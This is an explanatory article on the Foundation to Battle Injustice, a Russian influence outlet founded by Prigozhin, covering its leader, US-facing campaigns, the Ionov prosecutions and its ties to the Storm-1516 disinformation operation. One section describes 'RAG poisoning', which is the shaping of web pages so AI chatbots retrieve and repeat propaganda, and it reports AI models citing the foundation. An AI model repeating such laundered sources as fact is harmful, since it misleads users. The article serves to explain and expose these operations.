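# The Foundation to Battle Injustice, the Russian influence outlet founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin

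## What the Foundation to Battle Injustice is

The Foundation to Battle Injustice is a Russian organisation that publishes articles accusing Ukraine and Western governments of serious abuses. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the businessman who headed the Wagner mercenary group, created it on 23 March 2021, and it continued after his death in August 2023. The foundation presents itself as a human-rights group. The European Union sanctioned it in July 2025 and regards it as a fake human-rights group that takes part in influence operations (organised, deceptive efforts to shape opinion in another country). *GEO for Geopolitics*, a 2026 study by Miller, Perry and Devine for the British think tank Demos, found AI models citing the foundation's articles.

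### Prigozhin's earlier influence work

Prigozhin, born in Leningrad in 1961, spent most of the 1980s in prison for robbery and fraud. He owned a hot dog stand in the 1990s and then built a catering business with ties to the Kremlin, which earned him the nickname "Putin's chef". His private army, Wagner, fought in Ukraine and Syria and provided security in several African countries in return for a share of the income from mines and other resources.

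Prigozhin's other well-known venture was the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg, which the press called a "troll factory". Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated Russian interference in the 2016 US presidential election, concluded that Prigozhin had established and funded the agency, according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. Its staff ran social media accounts under invented identities. The 2023 digest *Yevgeny Prigozhin*, which summarizes six years of research by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), dates the agency's English-language activity on Twitter from at least 2013 to 2018. The accounts posed as Americans on opposing political sides, including far-right activists and Black Lives Matter supporters. One of them, @TEN_GOP, passed as an American conservative for more than eighteen months and fooled journalists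 and members of the Trump campaign.

Prigozhin already had several kinds of influence projects when he created the foundation. *Life After Death* (Wahlstrom, Mainor and Kapellmann Zafra, 2024), a review for Google's security firm Mandiant, describes covert campaigns alongside an openly run media company, Patriot Group, whose outlets included the Federal News Agency. In 2020, people linked to the Internet Research Agency were running two fake news sites for Americans. The "Newsroom for American and European Based Citizens" was aimed at right-leaning readers, while "Peace Data" was aimed at the left and reportedly paid real writers who did not know whom they were working for.

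Wahlstrom and colleagues sort the Prigozhin campaigns they reviewed into three types: wholly covert campaigns, those run by Russian organisations that operate openly and claim to be independent, and those run through local partners abroad who are probably paid. Their example of the second type is Cyber Front Z, a patriotic Telegram channel that appeared in the first days of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The foundation is nearly a year older and presents itself in much the same way. Unlike a fake Twitter account, it has a name, a website and a public head whom journalists can quote.

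On 26 February 2021, the FBI added Prigozhin to its wanted list and offered up to $250,000 for information leading to his arrest. According to The Moscow Times' *FBI Adds ‘Putin’s Chef’ to Wanted List, Offers $250K Reward* (2021), the bureau accused him of conspiracy to defraud the United States by sponsoring the Internet Research Agency, and he called the move "a witch hunt". The foundation was founded twenty-five days later. Its name and the timing suggest that the reward may have prompted its creation, but they don't prove it.

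On 23 June 2023, after months of publicly attacking Russia's military leadership, Prigozhin led Wagner in an armed mutiny. His men took Rostov and the headquarters of the Southern Military District, then drove to within 200 kilometres of Moscow before standing down. He died in a plane crash in the Tver region on 23 August. Between the mutiny and his death, President Vladimir Putin acknowledged that the Russian state had "fully funded" Wagner from the federal budget. DFRLab takes this as confirmation that Prigozhin's ventures were an extension of the state. That is hard to dispute for Wagner, but Putin did not mention the foundation, so his remark does not establish who paid for it.

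### The name and its translations

The organisation's Russian name is *Fond borby s repressiyami*, or "Foundation for the Fight Against Repression". Its initials, ФБР (FBR in Latin letters), are also the Russian abbreviation for the American FBI, the *Federalnoye byuro rassledovaniy*. The usual English name replaces "repression" with "injustice" and keeps the pun, since the initials of "Foundation", "Battle" and "Injustice" spell FBI. Researchers usually abbreviate the name to R-FBI, with the R standing for "Russian". The web address, fondfbr.ru, combines *fond*, the Russian word for "foundation", with the Russian initials.

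*Still marching on(line)*, a 2025 investigation by Nazari, Buziashvili and colleagues into Russian interference in Moldova's elections, connects the foundation's name with *maskirovka*, the Soviet military doctrine of camouflage. That fits the human-rights label, but it fits the pun in the name less well, since a Russian reader sees at once that the initials mock the FBI.

The translations matter in practice because banks, web hosts and other companies screen their customers against sanctions lists largely by name. OpenSanctions, a database that gathers such lists, shows the EU entry under French (*Fondation pour la lutte contre l'injustice*), Polish, Hungarian and Portuguese names. All four use the English name's "injustice" instead of the Russian name's "repression", so a search for a literal translation of the Russian name could miss the entry. In a 2025 report, SGDSN, the French government's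 secretariat for defence and national security, uses another variant, the abbreviation FCI. The foundation's web address is a more consistent identifier than any of these names.

### Its own account and the European Union's

The foundation claims that its purpose is to expose discrimination and censorship and to investigate cases of persecution, according to Nilsson-Julien's 2026 Euronews article *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*. It publishes in Russian, English, German and French. Much of its output consists of long "investigations", and its site also carries interviews conducted by the foundation's head.

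Researchers at Clemson University in South Carolina sorted the reports that the foundation published between April 2021 and March 2024 by theme. The recurring themes were political corruption, political repression, corrupt courts, paedophilia and discrimination against particular groups. Human-rights organisations commonly cover some of these subjects, but the foundation's choice of audience is more unusual. Nazari and colleagues compare two articles that they think the foundation aimed at left-wing readers with an interview meant for the right. The articles were about violence against women in Ukraine and Western governments persecuting people for criticising the LGBT community. In the interview, an American pastor discussed the loss of traditional values. They conclude that the foundation has no interest in promoting any one viewpoint and focuses on whatever divides people in the West.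 They say they also drew on other articles and evidence. The Internet Research Agency had courted both sides in the same way. But real human-rights groups also take up cases from across the political spectrum, so the range of subjects does not prove the foundation's motive by itself.

The European Union's verdict rests on other grounds. In the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision amending Decision (CFSP) 2024/2643 concerning restrictive measures* (2025), member states call the foundation a "fake human-rights defence NGO". They give three reasons:

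- Prigozhin, the founder of Wagner, created it.
- It took part in numerous information operations against France and Ukraine, including one that accused French soldiers of kidnapping children from Niger just after the 2023 coup there.
- Since Prigozhin's death it has helped to amplify Storm-1516, researchers' name for a Russian operation that spreads invented stories, often through staged videos and fake news sites.

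A sanctions listing is a political decision by governments, and the Council printed its reasons in a few lines without the evidence behind them. Both accounts describe an organisation, founded in 2021, that publishes accusations of abuse, but they differ on whether the accusations are honest. A human-rights group can be partisan, or have an unsavoury founder, and still document real victims. The charge of fakery therefore depends mostly on whether the people in the foundation's stories exist and the events happened.

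### Oksana Vovk, known as Mira Terada

The foundation's head is Oksana Vovk, a Russian born in 1988 who goes by Mira Terada. Before she worked for Prigozhin, she served a prison sentence in the United States. The fullest account of the case is *US court sentences Russian national Mira Terada to 30 months behind bars*, a February 2020 dispatch from the Russian state news agency TASS. Finnish border guards detained her on an Interpol warrant requested by the United States. They stopped her at Helsinki airport on 15 December 2018, while she was travelling from St Petersburg to Spain. Finland extradited her on 20 June 2019. American prosecutors accused her of drug trafficking and money laundering while she lived in the United States from 2013 to 2016.

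She at first denied the charges, and the Russian embassy promised her consular and legal support, TASS reported while the case was pending. She then pleaded guilty to money laundering and so avoided a conviction for drug trafficking. Prosecutors asked for 46 months in prison, but Judge Claude Hilton of the federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, sentenced her to 30, taking into account six months she had already spent in a Finnish jail. Her lawyer expected her to be paroled after 17 months in custody and then deported to Russia.

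TASS is owned by the Russian state, but it had no obvious motive to invent a guilty plea by a Russian citizen whom the embassy was defending. The Moscow Times' *Russia Detains Suspected American Drug Smuggler* (2019), which drew on the St Petersburg news site Fontanka, gives the same former name, arrest in Finland and extradition. Terada was the surname of her American ex-husband.

Her path from an American prison to the foundation is less well documented. Vatnik Soup's *Mira Terada* (2023), a profile by an activist who catalogues pro-Kremlin figures, dates her return to Russia to 2021 and calls her "Prigozhin's personal propagandist". The profile is hostile to her and does not establish her role when the foundation began.

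She also has a role in the BRICS Journalists Association, a Russian body that the EU sanctioned at the same time for passing off pro-Russian disinformation as independent journalism. The EU's entry for the association mentions her, but the wording leaves unclear which of the two organisations she heads. *Disinformation update*, a gnidaproject newsletter that tracks Russian campaigns, lists her as one of several chairs of the association. Another chair, according to the newsletter, posed as an expert in a foundation campaign against the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, in April 2024.

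### Staff, money and control since 2023

Beyond Vovk, little is public about who works for the foundation or what it costs to run. The only identifying details in its EU sanctions entry are a creation date and a web address, while the entry for Tigerweb, a web company in Crimea sanctioned in the same decision, includes a street address and a registration number. OpenSanctions lists the foundation's legal form and status as "not available".

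The Russian government moved quickly against part of Prigozhin's media business after the mutiny. Patriot Group closed, and the troll factory reportedly did too. But some of his campaigns aimed at foreigners continued. Wahlstrom and colleagues think the authorities probably knew about them and could have stopped the ones based in Russia. The same reasoning applies fairly strongly to the foundation, which has a public website at a Russian address and a head who appears under her own name. The Russian state seems at least willing to let it operate, though this doesn't show that the state gives it orders.

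Nazari and colleagues write that the Internet Research Agency "seems to have resurrected" as the foundation. But Prigozhin created the foundation more than two years before the agency reportedly closed, so for a time both existed. Former agency employees may well have joined the foundation afterwards, but a shared founder and similar methods do not establish that they did.

The better evidence concerns the foundation's ties to Storm-1516. *Writers of the Storm* (Warren, Linvill and colleagues, 2024), the Clemson team's report on that operation, found the two "tightly connected", with behaviour too closely matched to be explained by coincidence or shared aims. It is uncertain how they divide the work. The EU says the foundation amplifies Storm-1516's stories, whereas Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports that the foundation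 may produce some of them.

This matters for the question of the foundation's funding because several governments believe Russian military intelligence, the GRU, is behind Storm-1516. Ukrainian intelligence said GRU Unit 29155 paid for the operation's servers and AI tools, and named Yury Khoroshenky as the officer who coordinates it. France's SGDSN, whose unit VIGINUM investigated the operation, called Khoroshenky a "potential" officer of Unit 29155. The Ukrainian account describes only payments for Storm-1516. GRU money may also reach the foundation, which would explain how it survived Prigozhin's death, but no one has publicly traced a payment.

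### Influence operations and AI retrieval

Unlike open propaganda, an influence operation hides who is speaking, whether the story is true, or how many people are really repeating it. A typical one begins with a claim from a source that nobody can trace to a government, such as a throwaway account or a supposed whistleblower. Other outlets then repeat the claim until its origin is hard to see, which Clemson researchers call "narrative laundering" (Defense One, 2024). According to the US Treasury's March 2022 press release, *Treasury Sanctions Russians Bankrolling Putin and Russia-Backed Influence Actors*, outlets that Russian intelligence directs republish one another's articles, slightly larger and slightly more credible outlets cite them, and the story reaches readers who would never have opened the original site. An organisation that calls itself a human-rights foundation is useful in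 this process because later writers can attribute the claim to "a human-rights foundation" and sound well sourced.

AI systems give such a story another way to reach readers. The model, which writes the text, is trained on a huge stock of documents, and Lawfare has warned that some of these may be laundered propaganda. For recent or obscure subjects, many systems also search the web when they answer. The system turns the user's question into a search, fetches pages that seem to match, and gives the model passages from them along with the question. The model then writes its answer, often with links. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A chatbot is a consumer product built on a model, and its makers can add further instructions and filters around these steps. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, uses "RAG poisoning" to mean planting or shaping web pages so that AI systems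 will retrieve and repeat them, which requires no access to the model. A link in an answer shows that the system found a page, but not that anyone judged the page reliable or that the answer endorses it, since an answer can also cite an article in order to reject it.

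## Its work aimed at the United States, 2021 to 2022

The foundation began as part of Prigozhin's quarrel with the American authorities. On 22 March 2021 he filed a criminal complaint in Russia against several US officials, including then FBI director Christopher Wray. The next day he wrote to the FBI, describing himself as "a squeaky clean person" whom fraudsters were accusing of fraud. The press office of his company Concord announced the foundation the same day. According to Al-Mashareq's *Kremlin influence agent Prigozhin faces harsh reality as international fugitive* (2021), the foundation was supposed to fight for human rights in Western countries and support activists there. Almost two weeks later, it still had no website, spokesperson or social media accounts and had not disclosed who worked for it.

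By the summer of 2021, the foundation had a website. That September, the French newspaper Le Monde called the United States the foundation's "number one target", in an article available in English through the Institute of Mass Information's *Prigozhin's influence agency offers sponsorship to French media* (2021). The foundation mainly posted cases of violence against citizens of Western countries, and most of the victims were African-Americans. Le Monde criticized the foundation in other respects but said these cases were real.

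### Police violence

In an early campaign, the foundation wrote an open letter to the UN Human Rights Council about the American police. It called for an emergency meeting of the UN Security Council and proposed sending a "humanitarian mission" to the United States. It said that American police had shot more than a thousand people between May 2020 and May 2021, the vast majority of them African-American, and accused the police of starting a "racially motivated civil war". The news site Modern Ghana carried a sympathetic article on the letter.

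The letter's examples involved real people. Officers of the US Marshals Service killed Frankie Jennings while trying to arrest him. They said he had posed a deadly threat, and the foundation complained that they gave no evidence. Police in Ohio killed sixteen-year-old Ma'Khia Bryant. In the version that Modern Ghana relayed, she had called the police herself because strangers were threatening her, and the officers shot her instead of helping. Police body-camera video showed Bryant lunging at another young woman with a knife when the officer fired. Modern Ghana's version omitted the knife, and with it the fact readers needed to understand Americans' bitter argument over whether the officer had to shoot.

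The foundation also exaggerated a real disparity in police shootings. Its figure of a thousand is about right for the number of people American police shoot dead in a year, but roughly a quarter of them are Black, not the vast majority as it claimed. That is still about twice Black Americans' share of the population.

Here the foundation used real abuses selectively and exaggerated them, whereas the EU later accused it of fabrication. The US Treasury said in March 2022 that Prigozhin had coordinated messages in early 2021 to spread disinformation about the US government, but did not tie that charge to the foundation. The letter's demands give more reason to doubt that the foundation was trying to help victims, because the United States was never going to admit a humanitarian mission at the request of a man on the FBI's wanted list. The letter makes more sense as publicity, perhaps not mainly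 for Americans. The article in Modern Ghana presented it as a sign that Russians were tired of Western groups accusing their country of abuses.

It is harder to establish which Americans the foundation dealt with. The article quotes Bryant's aunt, Hazel Bryant, but nothing in it suggests that anyone from the foundation spoke to her. The foundation also claimed to collaborate with many recognised organisations. One of them, Amnesty International, told Le Monde it had never cooperated with the foundation in any way.

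The foundation's approach to possible partners in France that summer is better documented. Someone signing as "Ivan Karamazov", the name of a Dostoevsky character, wrote to French media outlets and associations that worked on police violence and offered to finance an information campaign. When Le Monde telephoned, a representative of the foundation hardly understood the questions about its interest in France and kept returning to the "tariff" for a collaboration. The representative said the journalists could write articles themselves or adapt articles the foundation sent them. A human-rights group may fund journalism, but it would not normally supply the articles. It is not known whether the foundation made similar offers to Americans.

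The foundation was more open about Prigozhin's backing than the Internet Research Agency had been. Le Monde found his name displayed clearly on the foundation's website, and Modern Ghana's article mentioned his financial support.

Prisoners were a natural second subject for the foundation, whose head had served time in an American prison. It presented her as a victim of American "arbitrariness". The prosecutions that followed the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 would also have fitted its stated mission well. Le Monde noted that Putin himself brought them up when asked about human rights in Russia. It is less clear how much the foundation publicised them in its first year.

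### Aleksandr Ionov and the election for governor

The most serious American allegation involving the foundation is that Aleksandr Ionov, a Moscow activist, sought in the summer of 2021 to work with it on "the feasibility of directly supporting a specific candidate" in a 2022 US election for governor. The allegation appears in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Targets the Kremlin's Continued Malign Political Influence Operations in the U.S* (2022), which announced sanctions on Ionov on 29 July 2022.

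The Treasury described the foundation's part in this in a single sentence. It did not name the candidate or the state, or say whether the foundation agreed, whether any money was paid or whether the candidate knew. It added that Ionov had told the FSB, Russia's Federal Security Service, about the political ambitions of a "known U.S. person" that same summer, and that the FSB then took an interest in them. This person may have been the candidate, but the Treasury did not say so. The foundation was not among the four organisations the Treasury sanctioned that day.

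Ionov had founded the Anti-Globalization Movement of Russia in 2011, as a university student. According to *From informant to foreign agent*, a profile in the Russian investigative outlet The Insider, the movement soon went from street pickets to conferences in Moscow's top hotels, funded by government grants and attended by separatists from around the world. The Treasury traced some of its money to the National Charity Fund, a trust Putin created that collects money from state companies and oligarchs. Inside Russia, Ionov was better known as an informer. In 2021 he denounced several independent news outlets to the Justice Ministry, which then labelled them "foreign agents".

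Ionov also had much in common with the foundation. He sat on the public commission that monitors Moscow's jails, described himself as a human-rights activist and campaigned for Russians in American prisons, including Maria Butina, who pleaded guilty in 2018 to conspiring to act as an unregistered Russian agent. He said his website had raised about $30,000 towards her legal fees.

The Treasury called Ionov an FSB "co-optee", someone the service recruits to carry out assignments and report on people and events. It said that this relationship began by mid-2018 and that he also worked with other parts of Prigozhin's influence network to spread disinformation. Ionov told The Insider that he had no connection to the FSB and did not know the officers in question.

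The Treasury published little about the allegation concerning the governor's race, but there are reasons to take it seriously. American investigators had the contents of Ionov's iCloud account, including his chats with FSB officers, so the claim may well rest on his own messages. According to prosecutors, he had also tried something similar on a smaller scale in Florida. But an approach by Ionov does not show that the foundation itself had a plan. The foundation does not appear to have answered the claim publicly, and no court has tested it.

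### The criminal case

On the day of the sanctions, prosecutors in Florida unsealed an indictment accusing Ionov of conspiring to have Americans act as illegal agents of Russia, a charge that carries up to five years in prison. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Charged With Conspiring*, he had directed and paid political groups in Florida, Georgia and California under FSB supervision since at least December 2014. The California group wanted the state to secede. Ionov partly funded its 2018 protest at the Capitol in Sacramento and tried to get its founder to enter the governor's office. Afterwards he sent press coverage to an FSB officer, writing that the officer had asked for "turmoil" and adding "there you go".

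The Florida allegations are the closest parallel to the governor's race. Prosecutors said that Ionov monitored and supported candidates in the 2017 and 2019 city elections in St. Petersburg, Florida. When one of them reached the general election in 2019, an FSB officer wrote to Ionov about "our election campaign", and Ionov described the candidate as someone "whom we supervise". The two men may have exaggerated their role in these messages.

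A second indictment, in April 2023, added two FSB officers, Yegor Popov and Aleksei Sukhodolov, and four Americans. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Russian Intelligence Officers Charged with Conspiring*, three of the Americans, Omali Yeshitela, Penny Hess and Jesse Nevel, belonged to the African People's Socialist Party, a small revolutionary group in Florida that Yeshitela chaired. The fourth, Augustus Romain, had left the party and founded the Black Hammer group in Georgia. The three Russians remain at large and have not stood trial.

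The Americans stood trial in 2024. The appeal ruling, *United States v. Romain* (Pryor, 2026), recounts that Ionov paid for Yeshitela to visit Moscow twice in 2015. After the second trip, Yeshitela told party members it was clear that Ionov's movement was an "instrument of Russian government" and that this "does not disturb us". Ionov pledged $12,000 for a four-city protest tour in 2016 and sent $7,000. An FBI agent testified about evidence that Popov had supplied the money Ionov sent to the party. In March 2022 Ionov asked the party and Romain to protest against Meta, the owner of Facebook, and he booked flights and hotels for Romain's group.

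In 2015 Ionov also had Hess draft a petition to the United Nations accusing the United States of genocide against African people. The foundation's letter to the UN six years later raised a similar grievance, but Black American activists have done so there since the 1940s, so the resemblance is weak evidence of coordination. The foundation wrote in its own name, whereas Ionov needed Americans to speak. He told Hess that his movement could only be a co-writer or supporter, since "we're not exactly black to demand it for ourselves".

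The jury convicted all four of conspiracy. It acquitted Yeshitela, Hess and Nevel of acting as Russian agents, a charge Romain did not face. The judge sentenced all four to probation, five years for Romain and three for each of the others. Prosecutors had relied on a law that requires anyone acting in the United States under a foreign government's direction or control to notify the attorney general first. The law does not forbid pro-Russian speech, and the jury did not have to decide whether anything the defendants said was false.

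The defendants appealed on free-speech grounds. In July 2026, their lawyer told the court that prosecutors had never before used this law against political speech (Manins, 2026, *Political activists seek landmark free-speech ruling in novel case*). Judge Andrew Brasher replied that "no one's saying you can't disseminate this propaganda", only that you must register if you do it for a foreign government. After the hearing, Yeshitela said that registering would have been wrong because he was not a Russian agent.

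The appeals court upheld the convictions on 5 August 2026. The defendants had argued that they were Ionov's allies, who already agreed with him and were willing to do what he asked. This is the difficult part of the case, because the party had a long anti-colonial history of its own. Pryor answered that "direction" in the law means guidance, a looser standard than control, and that shared beliefs gave the party a motive to accept it. An appeals court must read the evidence in the way most favourable to the prosecution, so the ruling means that a reasonable jury could convict and does not rule out other readings.

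The verdict supports the general account that Ionov worked with the FSB and paid American activists, but it provides no direct evidence about the foundation. The Justice Department's two announcements and the appeal ruling do not mention the foundation or the 2022 governor's race.

### Effect on Americans

There is no evidence that the foundation's material changed American opinion or behaviour in this period, or even that many Americans read it. Nobody has produced figures for its American readership or traced a protest, a vote or a major news story to it. Colin Gérard, a French doctoral researcher who studied Russian influence, told Le Monde that the foundation had become more active in the early summer of 2021, but this describes only how much it published.

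Ionov's results were poor too, although he had money and willing local partners. The city council candidate prosecutors said he had supported lost in both 2017 and 2019. The Insider reports that she received 7 percent of the vote but does not make clear in which race. In 2020 Ionov reported to Popov that the two Black activist groups had demonstrated in more than 40 cities, but established media did not notice.

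Ionov had good reason to make such reports sound impressive. His movement asked the Florida party for links and attendance figures after the 2016 tour, and Yeshitela understood that Ionov had to justify the money. For the 2022 protest at Meta, Ionov wanted "a lot of videos and photos" to pass to the Russian media. His superiors and the Russian public were also an audience, and were probably easier to please than Americans. Le Monde suspected that Prigozhin had a similar motive, and launched such ventures, with or without the Kremlin's prior consent, in the hope of a later reward. If so, the foundation could be worth its cost to Prigozhin even if it persuaded few Americans.

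## Campaigns against France and Ukraine from 2023

By 2023 the foundation was also campaigning against France and Ukraine. Among other things, it accused French soldiers of kidnapping children from Niger. After Prigozhin died that August, its work became closely tied to that of Storm-1516.

### The kidnapping accusation in Niger

Soldiers in Niger overthrew President Mohamed Bazoum on 26 July 2023. The Logically Facts fact-check *The Nigerien junta has not ordered the armed forces to arrest any* (Doak, 2023) described him as one of the few pro-Western leaders in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara.

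The Council of the European Union mentions the kidnapping campaign in half a sentence of its sanctions decision. It does not say who the children were, what evidence the foundation offered or who repeated the accusation, and it cites no fact-check. It is also unclear from the wording whether the foundation made the accusation just after the coup or the soldiers had supposedly taken the children then. The Council clearly considers the accusation false and may have intelligence it chose not to publish, but its account explains very little about how the foundation invents a story.

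Fact-checkers also addressed other false stories about Niger at the time. Doak rejected a claim that the new junta had ordered the arrest of Europeans there. The German broadcaster DW debunked a TikTok video that supposedly showed the Nigerian army fighting in Niger.

An accusation against French soldiers would have found a receptive audience. The junta publicly accused France of meddling on 31 July. According to GZERO Media's *Niger junta calls out France*, the junta's spokesman later claimed that France was moving forces to Senegal, Ivory Coast and Benin to prepare an attack. The junta wanted France to withdraw its 1,500 soldiers from Niger, and a story about stolen children would have given ordinary people a reason to want the same.

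Rumours about French troops had already affected their operations in the region. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Disinformation, a weapon of war* describes how demonstrators in Kaya, Burkina Faso, barricaded a road and threw stones at a French supply convoy in November 2021. A rumour of uncertain origin had convinced them that the soldiers were taking weapons to jihadists. The convoy had to turn back.

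The kidnapping story also suited Russia's plans. The newspaper The Continent obtained 1,400 leaked pages about a Russian influence network known internally as "The Company" and shared them with other newsrooms, including Forbidden Stories. As early as August 2023, the network aimed to build "the largest anti-Western coalition in Africa". A month later, Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger formed the Alliance of Sahel States. Their juntas had their own reasons to unite, so the plan does not show that Russia created the alliance.

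French troops left Niger before the end of 2023. When soldiers mutinied in the capital in August 2026, Russian paramilitaries helped the army defeat them, according to Africanews' *Niger blames France for inciting failed mutiny* (2026). The government blamed France, which denied involvement. Russia has therefore gained much of what it wanted in Niger, but nobody has shown that the kidnapping story contributed.

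### How Storm-1516 works

In January 2024, Storm-1516's operators claimed that Ukraine was secretly developing nuclear weapons with Nigerien uranium from the French company Orano. The operation's first known story had appeared on 20 August 2023, three days before Prigozhin died. His death therefore cannot have prompted the operation, although the break-up of his media business after the June mutiny might have.

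Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University identified the operation in December 2023. The name came from Microsoft, which labels emerging groups "Storm" plus a four-digit number, as PolitiFact explained in an article republished by Poynter. Microsoft has called this group Neva Flood since March 2025.

VIGINUM, the SGDSN unit that monitors foreign interference online, attributed 77 operations to Storm-1516 between August 2023 and 5 March 2025. Of these, 35 aimed to damage Ukraine's image. The most common theme was that President Zelensky and people close to him were spending Western aid on themselves. The supposed purchases included two yachts, a casino in Cyprus and Hitler's "Eagle's Nest". The other 42 operations targeted Western politicians and elections, or Russian opposition figures in exile.

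In one example described by VIGINUM, the operators built a story around an invented Egyptian journalist, "Mohammed al-Alawi". In the first video, on 20 August 2023, he claimed that Zelensky's mother-in-law had bought a property in an Egyptian resort for five million dollars. On 21 December, a man posing as his brother said that Ukrainian intelligence had murdered al-Alawi for reporting it. The operators published both videos through throwaway accounts, their usual method at the time.

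Egyptian newspapers then carried the murder story, probably for money. VIGINUM found this laundering step in at least half of the 77 operations, and there is good evidence that the operators often pay for it. At least seven of the articles carried labels such as "sponsored", and The South African admitted that an intermediary had paid it about €620 to run a different Storm-1516 story.

Pro-Russian influencers and fake news sites could cite an Egyptian newspaper to present the alleged murder as local news. Clemson researchers found that the story appeared in 35 percent of X posts containing the word "Zelensky" during its first 48 hours. Egypt's interior ministry issued a denial.

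The operators often use actors. In September 2024 Microsoft told Fortune (2024) that a video blaming Kamala Harris for a hit-and-run accident was typical of the group, which often stages "whistleblowers" with sensational, unreported news. In an earlier video, a supposed employee of Cartier in New York said that Ukraine's first lady, Olena Zelenska, had spent more than a million dollars in the shop. Fact-checkers identified the woman as a student who had lived in St Petersburg. According to Clemson University's *Clemson Media Forensics Hub digs into Russian ‘narrative laundering’*, the Nigerian news site The Nation carried the story in early October 2023.

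Several operations targeted France. On 19 June 2024, ten days after President Emmanuel Macron called early parliamentary elections, the operators registered a web address almost identical to that of his coalition, Ensemble. The copied site offered voters a "Macron bonus" of €100 for their vote and told them to send their social security numbers to an email address. The email address belonged to Macron's party, so the operators probably wanted to embarrass the coalition rather than steal the numbers. A French-speaking man played a reporter interviewing people in the street for another story, that Paris had renamed a bridge in honour of the Red Army.

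### The foundation's part in Storm-1516

The Clemson researchers go further than the EU, which describes the foundation only as an amplifier of Storm-1516's stories. Defense One's *How a Kremlin-linked group is trying to sway American votes* (2024) quotes their belief that the foundation and Storm-1516 are "part of a common structure", in which the foundation and the BRICS Journalists Association maintain the distribution network. In November 2024 Linvill wrote of the foundation's "Storm-1516 campaign", as if the operation belonged to the foundation.

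VIGINUM says the exact division of work among the people and organisations involved remains uncertain, but it found that influencers linked to the foundation and the association spread almost all of Storm-1516's stories. Chay Bowes, an Irish journalist who has worked for the Russian state broadcaster RT, usually shared a story within hours of its first appearance. VIGINUM concludes from the timing and the ties among these people that someone probably asked them to spread the stories.

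The clearest example of such an arrangement involves Simeon Boikov, a pro-Russian blogger whom VIGINUM links to the foundation. He has lived in the Russian consulate in Sydney since 2022. Just before the 2024 US presidential election, he paid an American with a popular X account $100 to post a video in which a supposed Haitian immigrant planned to vote several times for Harris. The American told CNN about the payment and said Boikov had paid him about ten times before. Boikov's link to the foundation does not show that the foundation supplied the money.

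Both groups have also used West African actors to play Black Americans, according to the Clemson researchers. This is weaker evidence than the overlap in who spreads the stories, because one propagandist can easily copy another's casting.

In 2024 Microsoft considered Storm-1516 an offshoot of Prigozhin's Internet Research Agency, possibly run from St Petersburg by the agency's veterans. VIGINUM could not confirm all of this, but it found two operations that Storm-1516 and the agency's network must have coordinated. The network registered the website azov-france.fr on 20 October 2023. Ten days later Storm-1516 published a video of an Algerian who claimed to have joined Azov, a Ukrainian unit with far-right origins. The video seems to have been meant mainly to publicise the site, and accounts from the agency's network then helped to spread it. In December the two groups used much the same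 method to publicise a fake Ukrainian website that promoted gender transition.

This is strong evidence that parts of Prigozhin's organisation kept working with the people behind Storm-1516 after he died. It is less direct evidence about the foundation, which VIGINUM treats as part of the same network but does not mention in connection with either operation.

The 2025 campaign against Moldova shows more clearly what the foundation itself produced. Nazari and colleagues listed seventeen false stories from the months before the country's parliamentary election in September, attributing five to the foundation and twelve to Storm-1516. The Storm-1516 stories typically appeared as videos on newly created news sites, which the operators had padded with AI-rewritten articles. The foundation published its usual long articles on its own site. The same network of accounts promoted both sets of stories.

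### A foundation story from start to finish

On 29 August 2025 the foundation published a story on its website, in English and Russian, claiming that Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, had signed a decree in 2024 sending Moldovan criminals to Ukraine to carry out punitive operations and execute civilians and dissidents for Zelensky. Nazari and colleagues call the story fake. It cited an invented official document, whereas Storm-1516 more often used a whistleblower in a video.

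The foundation's articles on Moldova usually quote several supposed experts. One of them, Raphael Machado, commented on Moldovan nationalists in Ukraine's armed forces, probably for this story. Machado is a Brazilian political commentator with no apparent connection to Moldova. He is president of New Resistance, an organisation that the US State Department has described as neo-fascist and "quasi-paramilitary".

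VT Foreign Policy, a website that presents itself as an uncensored alternative outlet, then republished the story. It credited its version to Lucas Leiroz, another Brazilian, whom it describes as its correspondent in Brazil. He has written 474 posts for the site since September 2023, and his articles often cite the foundation. Leiroz is also a member of New Resistance, according to VIGINUM, and sits on the board of the BRICS Journalists Association. He had ties to both the publisher and the expert, although the three could look independent of one another.

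At least 30 English-language channels on X and Telegram then spread the story. Most linked to VT's version instead of the one on the website of the foundation, which the EU had sanctioned six weeks earlier.

The posts received more than four million views in total but few likes or comments. However, people reposted the foundation's stories more consistently than those of Storm-1516. Leiroz and a pro-war Russian blogger were among those who spread this story, so much of its audience was probably already sympathetic to Russia.

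### The BRICS Journalists Association

The BRICS Journalists Association takes its name from the group of countries that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. VIGINUM describes it as a dependency of the foundation and says that the foundation's head, Oksana Vovk, reportedly runs the association too. According to the EU, the association has also spread fake material from Storm-1516.

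Through the association, the foundation has access to journalists from several countries who can spread its stories. Besides Leiroz, the association's leadership has included Manish Jha, a journalist at the Indian television channel TV9, who has also helped spread Storm-1516's stories. A smaller circle of American, German, Finnish and Dutch influencers has links to both organisations. Their followers may think a claim comes from a local journalist and see no connection to a foundation in Russia.

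Leiroz has other Russian ties. At the Russian delegation's request, he presented a report at the UN Human Rights Council that accused Ukraine of using chemical weapons. He has also worked with Inforos, a Moscow news agency that Western governments attribute to the GRU's Unit 54777. These ties don't show that he takes orders from the GRU. His work for the association, Inforos and VT illustrates how one person can make a story seem to have several separate sources.

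### How firm the link to the Russian state is

John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer who moved to Russia in 2016, is the person most firmly tied to Storm-1516. He runs CopyCop, the network of fake news sites that carries nearly all of the operation's stories. By March 2025 VIGINUM had connected at least 293 websites, past and present, to the network through their registration and technical set-up. The oldest were Dougan's own sites, including one that sold computer equipment. The foundation has published some of its "investigations" on the network.

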